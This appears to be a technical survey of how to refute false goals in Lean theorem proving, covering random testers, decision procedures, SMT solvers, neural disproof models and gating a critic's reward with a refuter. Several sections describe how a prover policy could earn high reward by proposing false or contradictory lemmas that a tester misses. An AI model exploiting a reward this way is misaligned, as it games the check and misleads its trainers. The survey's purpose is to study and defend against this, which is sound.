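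Enumerating the possibilities quickly becomes infeasible. If the hypotheses also say that ∘ forms a group, the smallest counterexample has six elements, and there are 6³⁶, or about 10²⁸, operations on six elements. Nitpick therefore translates the problem into a formula with true-or-false variables and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. The solver can rule out many operations at once.

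Nitpick can't represent all the natural numbers in a finite model, so it keeps an initial stretch, such as 0 to 9, and treats anything larger as unknown. It labels a counterexample "genuine" if it refutes the goal and "potentially spurious" if it may be a product of this approximation. If Nitpick finds no model up to size 10, the goal may still have a counterexample of size 11, or only infinite ones. For example, no finite model can refute the claim that every one-to-one function from a type to itself is onto, because the claim is true for finite types. It is false for the natural numbers, where n ↦ n + 1 is one-to-one but never reaches 0.

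Isabelle's Quickcheck sits between Nitpick and Plausible. It can test random values, enumerate all small values in order, or evaluate a goal with parts of a value left open and fill them in only as needed. Enumeration suits losing steps such as `left` and `exfalso` because their counterexamples are often tiny.

### When a failed proof refutes the goal

A decision procedure settles every statement of some restricted kind. Its failure to prove a goal refutes the goal only if the goal is of that kind, the procedure is complete (it proves every true statement of that kind), and the procedure finished rather than stopping at a time or step limit.

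Lean has four tactics that are useful here. On a true goal within its reach, each returns a proof that Lean checks. They differ more on the other goals:

| Tactic | Goals it accepts | Result on a false goal | Result on an undecided goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| `decide` | Statements that Lean can evaluate, with no free variables or metavariables | Evaluates to "false", with a proof of the negation | Error because the evaluation can't start or finish |
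| `omega` | Linear arithmetic on integers and natural numbers | Constraints on a "possible counterexample" | The same kind of message |
| `lia` | Linear integer arithmetic, with other terms treated as unknowns | Failure, with values for the variables | Failure, often also with values |
| `bv_decide` | Booleans and integers of a fixed number of bits | Values for the variables | Timeout, or a "potentially spurious" counterexample |

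`lia` provides the integer solver of `grind`, Lean's general-purpose automatic tactic, as a separate tactic. The Lean Language Reference's *Linear Integer Arithmetic* describes the solver as complete for linear integer arithmetic, where goals may contain sums, constant multiples, comparisons and divisibility, but no products of variables. The solver assigns values to variables one at a time. Suppose it has set x = 1 and needs a y such that 3 divides 3y + x + 1. No y works, because 3y + 2 is never a multiple of 3. The solver then derives that 3 must divide x + 1 and chooses a different x.

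The `exfalso` goal x > 0, y > x ⊢ False is linear. `lia` can't prove it, and since the solver is complete, that failure refutes the goal. Anyone can confirm this with values such as x = 1, y = 2.

The goal with the dropped hypothesis is different, because it contains squares. `lia` treats x² and y² as new unknowns u and v that have no connection with x and y. It therefore works on

y > x ⊢ v > u

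which it can't prove. But the original theorem becomes x > 0, y > x ⊢ v > u, which it can't prove either. The tactic fails on both, although the theorem is true and the weakened goal is false. A reward that treated failure as refutation would punish the sound state and the dead end alike.

Completeness also depends on the settings. Lean's *Init.Grind.Tactics*, the documentation of `grind`, warns that the solver becomes incomplete once it reaches its step limit. An optional setting speeds up the search by accepting fractions, and this loses completeness too. Take one of the documentation's examples:

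27 ≤ 11x + 13y ≤ 45, −10 ≤ 7x − 9y ≤ 4 ⊢ False

No integers satisfy these hypotheses, so the goal is true. The fractions x = y = 3/2 do satisfy them, since 11x + 13y is then 36 and 7x − 9y is −3. A solver that accepted these values as a counterexample would reject a sound use of `exfalso`.

`omega` is an older tactic for much the same kind of goal, but its failure is weaker evidence that a goal is unprovable. It implements only part of a 1991 algorithm by William Pugh, according to the chapter *omega* in Lean 4 自动化内幕, a Chinese guide to Lean's automation. The missing parts handle cases where fractions satisfy the constraints but integers may not. A list of wanted features for Lean still included turning `omega` into a full decision procedure when Ezeh (2024) asked about that entry in *Tactic wishlist*. Rocq had its own incomplete `omega`, which Crégut, in *Omega*, a page of Rocq's manual,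 advises users to replace with the complete `lia`.

The rest of `grind` has no such guarantee. It applies library lemmas, splits cases and combines several solvers, with limits on how far each can go. When it fails on a goal about lists or functions, the cause could as easily be a missing lemma as a false goal.

`decide` avoids these uncertainties by evaluating the whole statement. According to the Lean community's *Automation*, `decide` needs a program that computes whether the statement is true, and the statement can't contain free variables or metavariables. If P, Q and R are true-or-false values, `decide` can check all eight combinations and refute the goal that `left` produced. It can't check a statement for every integer this way. It is more useful for confirming counterexamples from other tools, because mostly arithmetic remains once values replace the variables.

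`bv_decide` passes goals about bits to a SAT solver. If the solver finds that no assignment refutes the goal, it returns a certificate that Lean checks. The `grind` documentation recommends `bv_decide` for problems with thousands of case splits. Its arithmetic has a fixed width, so a designer can't directly give it goals about ordinary integers. For example, x + 1 > x is true for every integer, but among unsigned 8-bit numbers it fails at x = 255, where x + 1 wraps to 0.

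### Checking a returned model

A solver that treats a term as an unknown can return a model that no real values match. The Lean Language Reference shows what happens with the true goal

⊢ x² ≥ 0

The integer solver returns x = 0 and x² = −1. Substituting x = 0 into the original goal gives 0 ≥ 0, which is true, so the model is not a counterexample.

Functions cause a similar problem. In another of the reference's examples, the hypotheses force y to be 0, and the goal is to prove f(x + y) = 0 from f(x) = 0. With one feature of `grind` switched off, the solver returns x = 0, y = 0, f(x) = 0 and f(x + y) = 4. But x and x + y are both 0, so f would need two different values at 0. That feature passes equalities such as x = x + y between the solvers. With it on, `grind` proves the goal.

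`omega` returns even less than a model. On a false goal with the hypotheses a < 10 and b < 10 and the conclusion a + b > 20, the blog post *omega tactic in lean* shows it listing the ranges that a and b may take. A pipeline has to pick values from those ranges, such as a = b = 0, and test them. The list may also be impossible to satisfy. In April 2025, Sabbir Rahman posted an example on the Lean community's chat forum with natural numbers a and b:

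⊢ 2ᵃ = 2ᵃ + b − b

This is true, but `omega` treated 2ᵃ as an unknown integer and described a "possible counterexample" in which 2ᵃ is at most −1.

`bv_decide` at least marks such cases. According to Lean's documentation, it replaces a definition it doesn't recognise with an unconstrained variable. If the final assignment depends on such a replacement, the tactic reports a "potentially spurious counterexample" instead of a "counterexample". An assignment marked this way can still refute the goal. In *Variable Macro For bv_decide*, Bender-Stone (2025) posted a false goal about two 2-bit numbers, and the tactic reported a counterexample with both numbers equal to 3. When the numbers were the two entries of a vector, it reported the same values as potentially spurious. They still refute the goal, because a vector with two entries equal to 3 exists.

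The remedy is the same in all these cases: substitute the values into the original Lean goal and have Lean check the result. For the goal with the dropped hypothesis, the complete check is short:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ x y : Int, y > x → y * y > x * x := by
  intro h
  exact absurd (h (-2) 1 (by decide)) (by decide)
```

The first `decide` confirms that the values satisfy the hypothesis, and the second confirms that they violate the conclusion. If a model fails this check, the goal remains unresolved, because another assignment may still refute it.

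### SMT solvers and the study of Euclid's *Elements*

SMT solvers extend SAT solvers with arithmetic, functions and other mathematical objects. To refute a goal, a tool uses the solver to search for values that satisfy the hypotheses and the negated conclusion. For the weakened theorem about squares, the solver searches for integers with y > x and y² ≤ x². It can return "satisfiable" with a model such as x = −1, y = 0, "unsatisfiable" if no such values exist, or "unknown". The "unknown" result is needed because no algorithm can decide every formula with products of integer variables.

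Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, used SMT solvers to check written proofs from Euclid's *Elements*. Their system, Pistis, translates a proof into Lean sentence by sentence and then tries to prove each step, giving the solver 30 seconds per attempt. If the solver fails, a language model proposes intermediate lemmas. If the step remains unproved, Pistis can try to refute it.

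Pistis refuted a step in an AI-written proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The proof extended side AB beyond B to a point D and claimed that angle CBD was a right angle. Base angles are always acute, so CBD is always obtuse. With the help of an SMT-based tactic, Pistis derived the negation of the claim from the hypotheses, and this derivation certified that the step was wrong.

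Mao and colleagues also allow a weaker form of refutation, the ordinary counterexample, for claims that hold in some diagrams but not in all. If a proof assumed that every isosceles triangle was equilateral, one isosceles triangle whose sides are not all equal would refute that assumption. The right-angle claim, by contrast, fails in every diagram that satisfies the hypotheses.

Deriving the negation of a conclusion from the hypotheses is a refutation only if the hypotheses are consistent, as Mao and colleagues assume. A training reward can't take this for granted, because a proof by contradiction works under contradictory hypotheses on purpose. From

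x > 0, y > x, y² ≤ x²

a solver can derive the negation of any conclusion, and also the conclusion itself. A refuter that looked only for the negation would reject goals inside a perfectly good proof. It should also produce values that satisfy the hypotheses, which is the same test that `exfalso` needs.

The study also shows that a failed proof attempt doesn't mean the goal is false. Pistis can check whether the facts a written step relies on are available at that point by trying six automatic tactics on each fact, the last based on an SMT solver. Of 311 such facts in 92 proofs, the tactics failed on 33, or about 11%. Mao and colleagues marked these as gaps in the written argument and passed them to the main proof search. The finished proofs contain no unproved placeholders, so the 33 facts were evidently true, and treating the failures as refutations would have produced 33 false alarms.

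### Goals outside the tools' reach

Real analysis is the most important gap for random testing. Lean has no general program for deciding whether two real numbers are equal, so Plausible can't evaluate most statements about them. Testing on fractions partly fills the gap, because a fractional counterexample also refutes the version about real numbers if the goal contains only polynomials and inequalities, with no quantifiers inside it. But it misses false goals whose only counterexamples are irrational, such as the claim that x² ≠ 2, which holds for every fraction but fails at x = √2.

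Replacing real numbers with fractions can also produce a false counterexample when the goal contains a quantifier. For example, "there is a z with z² = 2" is true for real numbers but false for fractions. A pipeline that tests an altered version of a goal should therefore accept a counterexample only if Lean confirms it on the original.

Predicates such as "f is continuous" create the same difficulty, since no finite calculation can decide them for an arbitrary function. GasStationManager (2025), in *Plausible beyond Decidable?*, suggested letting users supply a test that may return "gave up", for instance one that runs an automatic prover on each sample. Plausible could then test goals for which no evaluation program exists, though each sample would take longer.

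An SMT solver can still refute some goals that have functions as variables. The earlier goal was to prove that f(1) and f(2) are both positive from f(1) > 0 alone. The solver can treat f(1) and f(2) as two separate numbers and set f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 0. Since 1 and 2 are different arguments, a function with those values exists. Goals are harder to refute when they state properties of the whole function, such as continuity, or quantify over functions inside the goal. According to Li and colleagues, such higher-order statements hinder Nitpick and Plausible both in setting up the problem and in finding a solution.

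Goals that contain metavariables must be translated before any of these tools can help. `decide` rejects metavariables, and a random tester must not draw values for ?m as if it were an ordinary variable. Once the tool has rewritten the goals as a single "there is" statement, it can sample values for the other variables, but ?m must still be searched for. For example, if the statement is "there is an m with n < m and m < k" and the sample is n = 0 and k = 1, `lia` can finish the refutation, because its completeness covers the claim that no integer lies between 0 and 1.

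### Hit rates, running times and older practice

The documentation of Plausible and of Lean's solvers gives defaults and limits but no hit rates on goals from a proof search. The nearest measurement is for program specifications. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a 2026 post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, reports that random testing helped find specifications that were too weak in 10% of cases in leading benchmarks for verified code. The post recommends testing as a lightweight alternative to symbolic proof. The 10% is the share of specifications found to be faulty, so it doesn't show what fraction of the faulty ones testing missed.

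Running times depend heavily on the size of the goal. Mao and colleagues compared their proofs of the 48 propositions in Book I of the *Elements* with an earlier Lean version that left large steps to SMT solvers. Their proofs, built from small lemmas, compiled in 13.3 minutes, while the earlier version took more than 7.3 hours, and seven of its proofs didn't finish within an hour each. These times are for proving true statements, but the same solvers would be used to refute false ones. If a training run sent 10,000 goals to a solver and each used a full 30 seconds, they would take about 83 hours of solver time. Testing a few dozen random values first would remove many of the easy cases, such as the four goals in the table above.

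People who write proofs by hand have long used refuters this way. Isabelle can run Quickcheck automatically when a user states a lemma, so a counterexample may appear before the user starts the proof. In software verification, *Property-Based Testing* (Chen, Rizkallah and colleagues, 2022) describes random testing as a way to reduce the effort of formal proof.

ACL2, a prover for statements about programs in a dialect of Lisp, comes closest to what a training reward requires. Its functions are ordinary programs, so goals are easy to evaluate on concrete values. Since about 2011, the ACL2 Sedan, a development environment, has tested both the user's conjecture and the subgoals that ACL2 produces from it. The prover's simplifications can make a counterexample easier to find, for example by removing a hypothesis that random values rarely satisfy. ACL2 also generalises goals automatically, which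 can turn a true goal into a false one. When testing refutes a goal that came from a generalisation, the Sedan makes the prover go back and try something else, and the original conjecture stays open.

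## Refuting goals by proving the negation

Random testers can only work on goals that a program can evaluate, which rules out many goals about functions and real numbers. A prover can still refute such a goal by proving its negation. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the Lean prover of the same name. For a 1971 Putnam problem, the prover proposed the lemma that if a function f from the natural numbers to the integers never decreases, and f(mn) = f(m)·f(n) for all m and n, then f is a power function, f(n) = nᵏ.

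Evaluation alone can't confirm the second hypothesis for a sampled function, but the zero function refutes the lemma. It never decreases, 0 = 0·0 holds for every pair, and it isn't a power function because at 1 it equals 0, while 1ᵏ = 1. The prover found this function and proved in Lean that the lemma is false.

### The statement to prove

To refute a goal with hypotheses H and conclusion C, a prover has to prove its negation,

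∃x (H(x) ∧ ¬C(x)).

It is tempting to keep the hypotheses, negate the conclusion, and give the prover the new goal H ⊢ ¬C. But this new goal also applies to all x, so it claims that C fails for every x that satisfies H. That is a different statement, as three goals about an integer x show:

| Goal | Is the goal false? | "Some x satisfies H and not C" | H ⊢ ¬C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊢ x = 0 | Yes | Provable, with x = 1 | Not provable, since x could be 0 |
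| x > 0, x < 0 ⊢ x = 5 | No | Not provable | Provable |
| x > 0 ⊢ x < 0 | Yes | Provable, with x = 1 | Provable |

With the wrong target, a refuter would miss the first goal, which is false, and reject the second, whose hypotheses contradict each other. Both targets give the same result on the third goal because its conclusion fails for every x that satisfies the hypothesis. A designer who tested the refuter only on goals like the third would not notice the mistake.

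In the revised version of *Learning to Disprove*, Li and colleagues thank Terry Ding for pointing out an error in how they had formulated the counterexample target. As with the proofs from Euclid, a proof of H ⊢ ¬C refutes the goal if some x also satisfies H.

In Lean, the correct targets for two earlier false goals look like this:

```lean
-- y > x ⊢ y² > x²  (after dropping x > 0)
example : ∃ x y : Int, y > x ∧ ¬ (y * y > x * x) :=
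  ⟨-2, 1, by decide, by decide⟩

-- P, R ⊢ Q  (after `left`)
example : ∃ P Q R : Prop, P ∧ R ∧ ¬ Q :=
  ⟨True, False, True, trivial, trivial, fun h => h⟩
```

The second example shows that "some x" has to cover every variable in the goal, including the propositions P, Q and R. If the refuter treated Q as a fixed but unknown proposition, it could never prove "not Q". Local definitions, however, must stay fixed. If the pipeline exports the earlier goal about S(n), the sum of the first n odd numbers, without the definition of S, the refuter may disprove a different claim from the one in the original goal.

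A prover can also try to prove "it is not the case that H(x) implies C(x) for all x". In classical logic this is equivalent to the "some x" form, and a program can produce it by writing "not" in front of the closed goal. It also allows disproofs that don't identify a counterexample. For example, consider the claim that aᵇ is irrational whenever a and b are positive irrational numbers. Let c be √2 to the power √2. If c is rational, then a = b = √2 is a counterexample. If c is irrational, then a = c and b = √2 is a counterexample, because c to the power √2 is 2. This argument refutes the claim without showing which pair is the counterexample, so a pipeline that required concrete values would reject a sound disproof.

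### Training a model to disprove

Neural provers learn mostly by proving theorems, so they get little training in finding counterexamples. Li and colleagues train two small models for the task. One, based on Qwen3 8B, proposes a counterexample in ordinary mathematical language, and the other, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B, writes the Lean proof.

A program creates the training problems by removing a hypothesis from a theorem. The task is to find values that satisfy the remaining hypotheses but violate the conclusion. The program produced 575,039 problems from 321,929 theorems. Some of the theorems come from Lean's mathematical library, but most are lemmas and single steps from proofs that language models wrote for competition problems. The proofs for PutnamBench alone supplied 61% of the problems. Many of the problems therefore resemble the goals a prover encounters partway through a proof.

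Some of these candidate problems have no counterexample. Lean first discards any hypothesis that the original proof doesn't use, but a proof may use a hypothesis that the theorem doesn't need. For example, y > 0 is redundant in x > 0, y > 0, y > x ⊢ y² > x². A critic trained on a dataset that labelled all 575,039 candidates "false" would therefore learn that some true goals are false.

A model that never finds a counterexample to a hard problem gets no reward on it, so Li and colleagues add a smaller reward for partial progress. Any counterexample must violate the dropped hypothesis, and the second model therefore also tries to prove that some values do so. In their experiments, a proof of the full target was worth 0.8 and a proof of this easier one 0.2. Suppose the program dropped x > 0 from the theorem about squares:

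| Proposed values | Violates x > 0 | Satisfies y > x and violates y² > x² | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 2 | No | No | 0 |
| x = −2, y = 10 | Yes | No, since 100 > 4 | 0.2 |
| x = −2, y = 1 | Yes | Yes, since 1 > 4 is false | 1 |

The extra reward helped on 3,000 candidates kept out of training. These are the approximate shares that the models solved:

| Attempts per problem | Both rewards | Main reward only |
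|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 43% |
| 4 | 52% | 46% |
| 9 | 54% | 47% |

Every solved problem comes with a proof that Lean has checked, so at least 54% of these candidates are false.

The rewards in the first table assume that each proof uses the proposed values, but Lean checks only that suitable values exist. If the first model proposes x = −2, y = 10 and the second writes a proof with y = 1, the wrong proposal gets the full reward. Li and colleagues report that their 7B model often ignored the proposed counterexample. The disproof is still valid, so this matters only when the reward also trains the model that makes the proposals. If the proposal is a set of numbers, a designer can prevent the error by substituting them into the statement before asking for the proof.

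### Why an unsolved goal may still be false

Li and colleagues then tested the trained models on three problem sets and compared them with nine other language models and provers. The first set contains textbook problems that ask for a counterexample. The second comes from the proof steps of another prover, DSP+, and the third from machine translations of mathematical statements into Lean.

| Problem set | Problems | Solved in 1 attempt (trained models / best other) | Solved in 9 attempts (trained models / best other) |
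|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook counterexamples | 1,058 | 222 / 127 | 302 / 224 |
| Proof steps | 3,000 | 213 / 144 | 295 / 234 |
| Translated statements | 3,000 | 174 / 111 | 313 / 249 |

The set of proof steps is closest to what is needed for a training reward. The trained models proved 213 of its statements false (7%) in one attempt and 295 (10%) in nine, which leaves 2,705 unsolved. It would be a mistake to count those as true, since labelling the rest true after one attempt would have mislabelled at least 82 false statements. Further attempts would presumably prove more of them false.

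The translated statements suggest that the models miss many more false statements. Li and colleagues describe all 3,000 as unprovable, and if that means they are false, the models missed about 90% of them in nine attempts. But Li and colleagues also say that their benchmark "contains inaccuracies", so some of the statements may be true. The models could therefore be detecting about 10% of the false statements or a good deal more.

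That share determines how much a failed disproof says about a goal. Suppose 300 of 1,000 goals are false:

| Share of false goals that the refuter disproves | Goals left without a disproof | False goals among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 970 | 270 (28%) |
| 50% | 850 | 150 (18%) |
| 90% | 730 | 30 (4%) |

In the first row, the failed disproof barely changes the original 30% estimate. A designer would need to justify using the last row by measuring the detection rate on known false goals that resemble the ones in training. The trained models solved 54% of the dropped-hypothesis problems but only 10% of the proof steps. This may be because fewer of the proof steps are false or because their errors are harder to find than a missing hypothesis, but the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

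If attempts to prove and disprove a goal both fail, its provability remains unknown, since the goal may be hard to prove or disprove, or independent of the axioms.

### How provers treat goals that seem false

Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof to disprove statements as well as prove them. This makes sense when a program has translated the statements from ordinary mathematical language, since a mistranslation can be false. A prover that only tried to prove statements would use up its whole search budget on a false one and learn nothing.

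Goedel-Architect breaks a theorem into a graph of lemmas, tries to prove each one, and revises the graph when some proofs fail. The language model working on a lemma can instead submit a Lean proof of the lemma's negation. The system then records the counterexample and a suggested fix for the next revision. For the power functions, the revision added the hypothesis f(1) = 1, which excludes the zero function.

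The prover also disproved a lemma that doubling a number adds a zero at the end of its list of binary digits, using n = 5 as a counterexample. Lean's library lists the lowest digit first, so 5 is 1, 0, 1 and 10 is 0, 1, 0, 1, with the new zero at the front. The revision corrected this lemma and one about multiplying by four. A critic trained on ordinary mathematics could easily have rated the original lemma highly, because it is true of binary numbers as people write them.

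False lemmas are common. Chung and colleagues report verified disproofs on 292 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, with one to four disproved lemmas in each. The prover solved 200 problems without any revision, which requires a proof of every lemma, so the 292 must all be among the other 472 and make up 62% of them. The share of problems with false lemmas may be higher, since some false lemmas may not have been disproved. The experiments don't include a run without disproofs, so it is unknown how much they contributed to the final solve rate of 75.6%.

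When the budget for a lemma runs out, the model must report what it tried, suggest a fix, and diagnose the failure as either "statement wrong" or "proof too hard". For a lemma about polynomials with five distinct integer roots, the model chose "proof too hard" and suggested splitting the lemma into cases. The next revision did so, and the prover then solved the whole problem, so a penalty for failed lemmas would have discouraged a sound step.

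The "statement wrong" label covers both lemmas that the model has disproved and lemmas that are only suspected to be false, and the revision instructions describe all of them as false. During a search this does limited harm, since a mistaken suspicion leads at worst to an unnecessary rewrite. In training data, the label would mix disproved lemmas with guesses, so a pipeline should label a lemma false only if a Lean disproof accompanies the diagnosis.

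*LEVER* (Jain, Yao et al., 2026) describes a Lean prover that abandons subgoals suspected to be false without requiring a proof of the negation. The prover estimates the cost of proving each open goal and works on the combination of goals with the lowest estimated cost. If the language model working on a subgoal reports that it is false and gives an informal reason, LEVER sets the subgoal's cost to infinity and passes the reason on to later attempts at the parent goal.

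An ordinary failure only multiplies the cost estimate by a fixed factor, which depends on how much the cost varies between attempts at the same goal. If the factor were 1.5, three failures would raise an estimate of $0.10 to about $0.34, and the prover could still return to the goal. This is a sensible way to separate stuck goals from false ones, but it depends on an unchecked verdict. The critic in VERITAS once labeled a theorem false, and the prover later proved it. In LEVER, a mistake like that would permanently close a provable subgoal.

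Jain and colleagues left out formal disproof for simplicity, because disproof attempts can turn into long searches. This is reasonable for their purpose, since the kernel checks the final proof and a mistaken report that a goal is false can't make LEVER accept a wrong one. Such a report can make LEVER miss a proof, but the parent goal can often be proved another way. On 80 PutnamBench problems with a budget of $3 each, LEVER solved 96.3%, compared with 80.0% for a strong agent that works in a single conversation. A training reward has no such final check, so if it penalized every step that led to a goal reported false, the policy would learn from the mistaken reports too.

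*MechMath* (Qiu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that replaces the faulty parts of a Lean proof with placeholders and turns each placeholder into a separate subgoal. If a subgoal only leads back to an identical one, the prover tries again to prove it directly. After a set number of failed retries, it treats the subgoal as "unprovable" and ends the whole proof attempt. This rule prevents endless loops, but the subgoal may still be true. Even if it is false, the theorem may have another proof.

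MechMath can also create false subgoals. When it extracts a subgoal, a language model selects hypotheses for relevance and discards the rest, so losing a needed one can turn a true goal into a false one. A second language-model check looks for obvious counterexamples and missing hypotheses before the prover starts. If a false subgoal passes that check, any penalty should apply to the extraction, because the tactics that produced the original goal may have been sound.

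The three systems differ most in what they do without a disproof:

| System | Verified disproof | Suspected falsehood | Repeated failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Architect | Revises or drops the lemma | Usually revises or drops the lemma | Splits the lemma into easier ones |
| LEVER | Doesn't attempt one | Closes the subgoal permanently | Raises the estimated cost |
| MechMath | Not part of its pipeline | Screens subgoals before proving them | Ends the whole proof attempt |

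### A null result from TLA+

The strongest evidence against routine disproof attempts comes from TLA+, a language for specifying and verifying systems such as distributed databases. In *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation*, Zhou and Tripakis (2025) had a language model split each claim into sub-claims. Automatic provers checked that the sub-claims together implied the original claim, then tried to prove each one. The system also tried to prove the negation of every sub-claim, so that it could reject a split early. On 119 theorems, this step found no invalid sub-claim that the other checks had missed.

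They suggest that language models rarely propose trivially false sub-claims, or that the existing checks already reject bad splits because the sub-claims fail to imply the original claim. The first explanation is plausible. The second is less convincing for false sub-claims, because assuming a false sub-claim, like assuming a false lemma in Lean, makes the original claim easier to prove.

The refuter may also have been too weak. The system gave each proof task at most 45 seconds, divided among three automatic provers. These provers can fail on easy logic, and they ran out of time on one theorem even though one of the sub-claims was just its contrapositive. To disprove a sub-claim, they would also have had to find a counterexample themselves, whereas in Goedel-Architect a language model can propose one and revise it after reading Lean's response. If the TLA+ system had negated only the conclusion,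 it also could not have refuted any sub-claim that is false for some values and true for others.

The problems differ as well. Of the 119 theorems, 93 are mathematical, and the automatic provers solved 44% of those without any splitting. This left fewer chances to propose a false sub-claim than in Goedel-Architect, which revised its lemmas up to 16 times on much harder problems. The other 26 theorems are about distributed protocols, where a counterexample may be a whole state of the system. Engineers usually look for such errors with a model checker, which searches finite versions of the system and may be better than a prover at refuting false claims about protocols.

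Chung and colleagues count every disproof, while Zhou and Tripakis count only errors that no other check had caught. By the stricter standard, disproof can look useless even when it works, because no prover can prove a false lemma and the failed attempt exposes the problem anyway. However, a failed attempt doesn't show whether the lemma is false or just hard to prove. Proof search can often proceed without distinguishing the two cases, but assigning a training reward requires it.

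### When to attempt a disproof

Let q be the chance that a goal is false, d the chance that the attempt disproves it if it is false, and S the cost of the search that a disproof would save. An attempt that costs c pays for itself in saved search when

q · d · S > c.

With q = 0.3 and d = 0.5, the search saved must take at least about seven times as long as the attempt. With d = 0.1, it must take at least 33 times as long. In training, a disproof can also prevent a reward for a false goal, which can justify attempts that take more search time than they save.

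The results on proof steps suggest starting with a single attempt per goal. The first attempt at each of the 3,000 problems produced 213 disproofs, or one per 14 attempts. If later attempts went only to the problems still unsolved, the next three rounds would have taken roughly 180 attempts per new disproof, and the last five rounds roughly 390. These figures will vary with the prover and the goals, but such a steep drop in returns is a reason not to give every goal the same large budget.

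The extra attempts should go to goals where failing to detect that the goal is false would do the most harm, especially those the critic scores highly, since they would earn the largest rewards. Lemmas introduced with `have` should also get priority, because a false lemma makes the rest of the proof look easier. Goals that random testing or a decision procedure can handle should be tried with those methods first. If the theorem itself may be false, trying to disprove it is also worthwhile, since one success makes the entire search unnecessary.

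An informal suspicion that a goal is false is a good reason to attempt a disproof. If a language model proposes n = 0 as a counterexample, Lean can often check it almost instantly, without the long search that worried Jain and colleagues. If Lean confirms the counterexample, the goal is refuted. Otherwise, the pipeline has lost very little time.

A counterexample to one goal also refutes any goal with the same conclusion and only some of its hypotheses. For example, x = 2, y = 3 refutes x > 0, y > x ⊢ y > x², so it also refutes y > x ⊢ y > x². Provers often propose variants of the same bad lemma, so a pipeline that stores its counterexamples can try them on each new goal before it attempts another disproof.

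## Using refutation to gate the critic's reward

A gate is a rule that withholds or overrides the critic's reward according to a refuter's verdict. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) builds one into the training reward of a Lean prover for theorems about programs. The gated score comes from a formula rather than a learned critic, but the formula can also give a false goal a high score because the goal looks simple.

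### A gated reward for splitting theorems

A typical theorem for Goedel-Code-Prover says that if a program's input meets one condition, its output meets another. The policy proposes a plan, which is a set of lemmas along with a Lean proof that derives the theorem from them. The reward for a plan is

S = v · r,

where r measures how much simpler the lemmas are than the theorem, and v is the gate, which is either 0 or 1.

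To compute r, a program counts the operators in each statement, including logical ones such as "and" or "for all" and operations on data such as taking a list's length. This count is the statement's footprint, d. For a theorem G and lemmas L₁, …, Lₖ,

d̄ = T · log(exp(d(L₁)/T) + … + exp(d(Lₖ)/T)),

r = max(1 − d̄/d(G), 0).

The quantity d̄ is a smoothed maximum. When T is small, it lies just above the footprint of the most complex lemma.

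The gate v equals 1 if Lean accepts the proof of the theorem from the lemmas and a random tester finds no counterexample to any lemma. The tester, called quickcheck, extends Plausible and tries up to 1,000 samples per lemma, so it can miss the same kinds of counterexamples as other random testers.

In the paper's main example, a program searches a list in which one number occurs once and the others twice, and returns the number that occurs once. The theorem that the program is correct has footprint 18. One plan splits the theorem into a lemma about the unique number, with footprint 7, and a lemma about the other numbers, with footprint 8. With T = 1, d̄ is 8.31 and r is 0.54.

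A false lemma can do better than that. Li and colleagues give the example of a lemma claiming that a list is empty and also has positive length. Since this is a contradiction, Lean would accept a proof of the theorem from it. The table compares the sensible plan with a plan that consists of one false lemma of footprint 3:

| Plan | r | v | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two true lemmas, footprints 7 and 8 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 |
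| One false lemma, footprint 3, which quickcheck refutes | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| One false lemma, footprint 3, which quickcheck misses | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |

A language model used as a critic could make the same mistake. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) includes the prompt for such a critic, which awards up to 25 points each for reducing the remaining work, fitting the earlier steps, being specific, and avoiding repetition. None of these criteria covers whether a step is true. The false lemma y > x² could score well on all four, since it makes y² > x² easy to prove. A model that noticed the falsehood could still mark the lemma down, because the prompt reserves the lowest scores for irrelevant or harmful steps.

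### What the experiments measured

Li and colleagues tested the trained prover on three benchmarks, with 32 runs per problem:

| Benchmark | Problems | Theorems that quickcheck refuted | Runs in which a lemma failed quickcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | 189 | 23 | 46.4% |
| Clever | 161 | 10 | 31.8% |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 14 | 32.6% |

The last column counts a run if even one of its many proposed lemmas was false, so it doesn't mean that a third or more of the lemmas were false. The finished proofs contain about 14 lemmas on average. If each run proposed 14 and the errors were independent, a false-lemma rate of 3.6% would affect 40% of the runs.

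Some of the failures may also occur because the theorem itself is false. Any lemmas that imply a false theorem must include a false one, however good the policy is. Quickcheck refuted 47 of the 427 theorems, and runs on these would raise the failure rates if Li and colleagues counted them.

The simplicity score predicted success on Verina well, with an AUROC of 0.903 for separating the problems the prover solved from those it didn't. Like the VERITAS results, this concerns how hard a goal is to prove rather than whether it is false.

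The score is also zero for many sound plans. Li and colleagues applied it to theorems that people had already split into lemmas. It was positive for 9 of 14 theorems about program correctness, but zero for all 10 theorems from Lean's mathematical library. A gate can only reduce the reward, so it can't correct these errors.

Reinforcement learning with the gated reward raised the success rate on Verina by 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points, depending on the number of attempts. With 32 attempts, it rose from 66.1% to 68.8%. Li and colleagues had the resources for only one training run, so the gain might be partly due to chance.

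None of the experiments removes only quickcheck, so its effect on training is unmeasured. That effect would also be hard to isolate because, besides gating the reward, quickcheck filters the theorems used for training, helps select the example plans that the model imitates before reinforcement learning, and screens plans when the finished prover runs.

The training loop could amplify quickcheck's misses because the system adds the lemmas from its plans to the pool of training theorems. If a false lemma gets into the pool, any plan that implies it must contain another false lemma. A plan for it can therefore earn a reward only if quickcheck also misses every false lemma in the plan. Li and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

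### A rule for three verdicts

Goedel-Code-Prover's gate has two settings, but a goal can have three verdicts, and a reward based on a learned critic should treat each differently:

| Verdict | Evidence | Value of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Lean has accepted a proof | 1 |
| Refuted | Lean has confirmed a counterexample or a proof of the negation | 0, whatever the critic's score |
| Unresolved | Neither | The critic's score |

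If a step leaves several goals, its value should be the lowest of the goals' values, so that an easy main goal can't offset a refuted lemma. Goals that share a metavariable should count as one goal.

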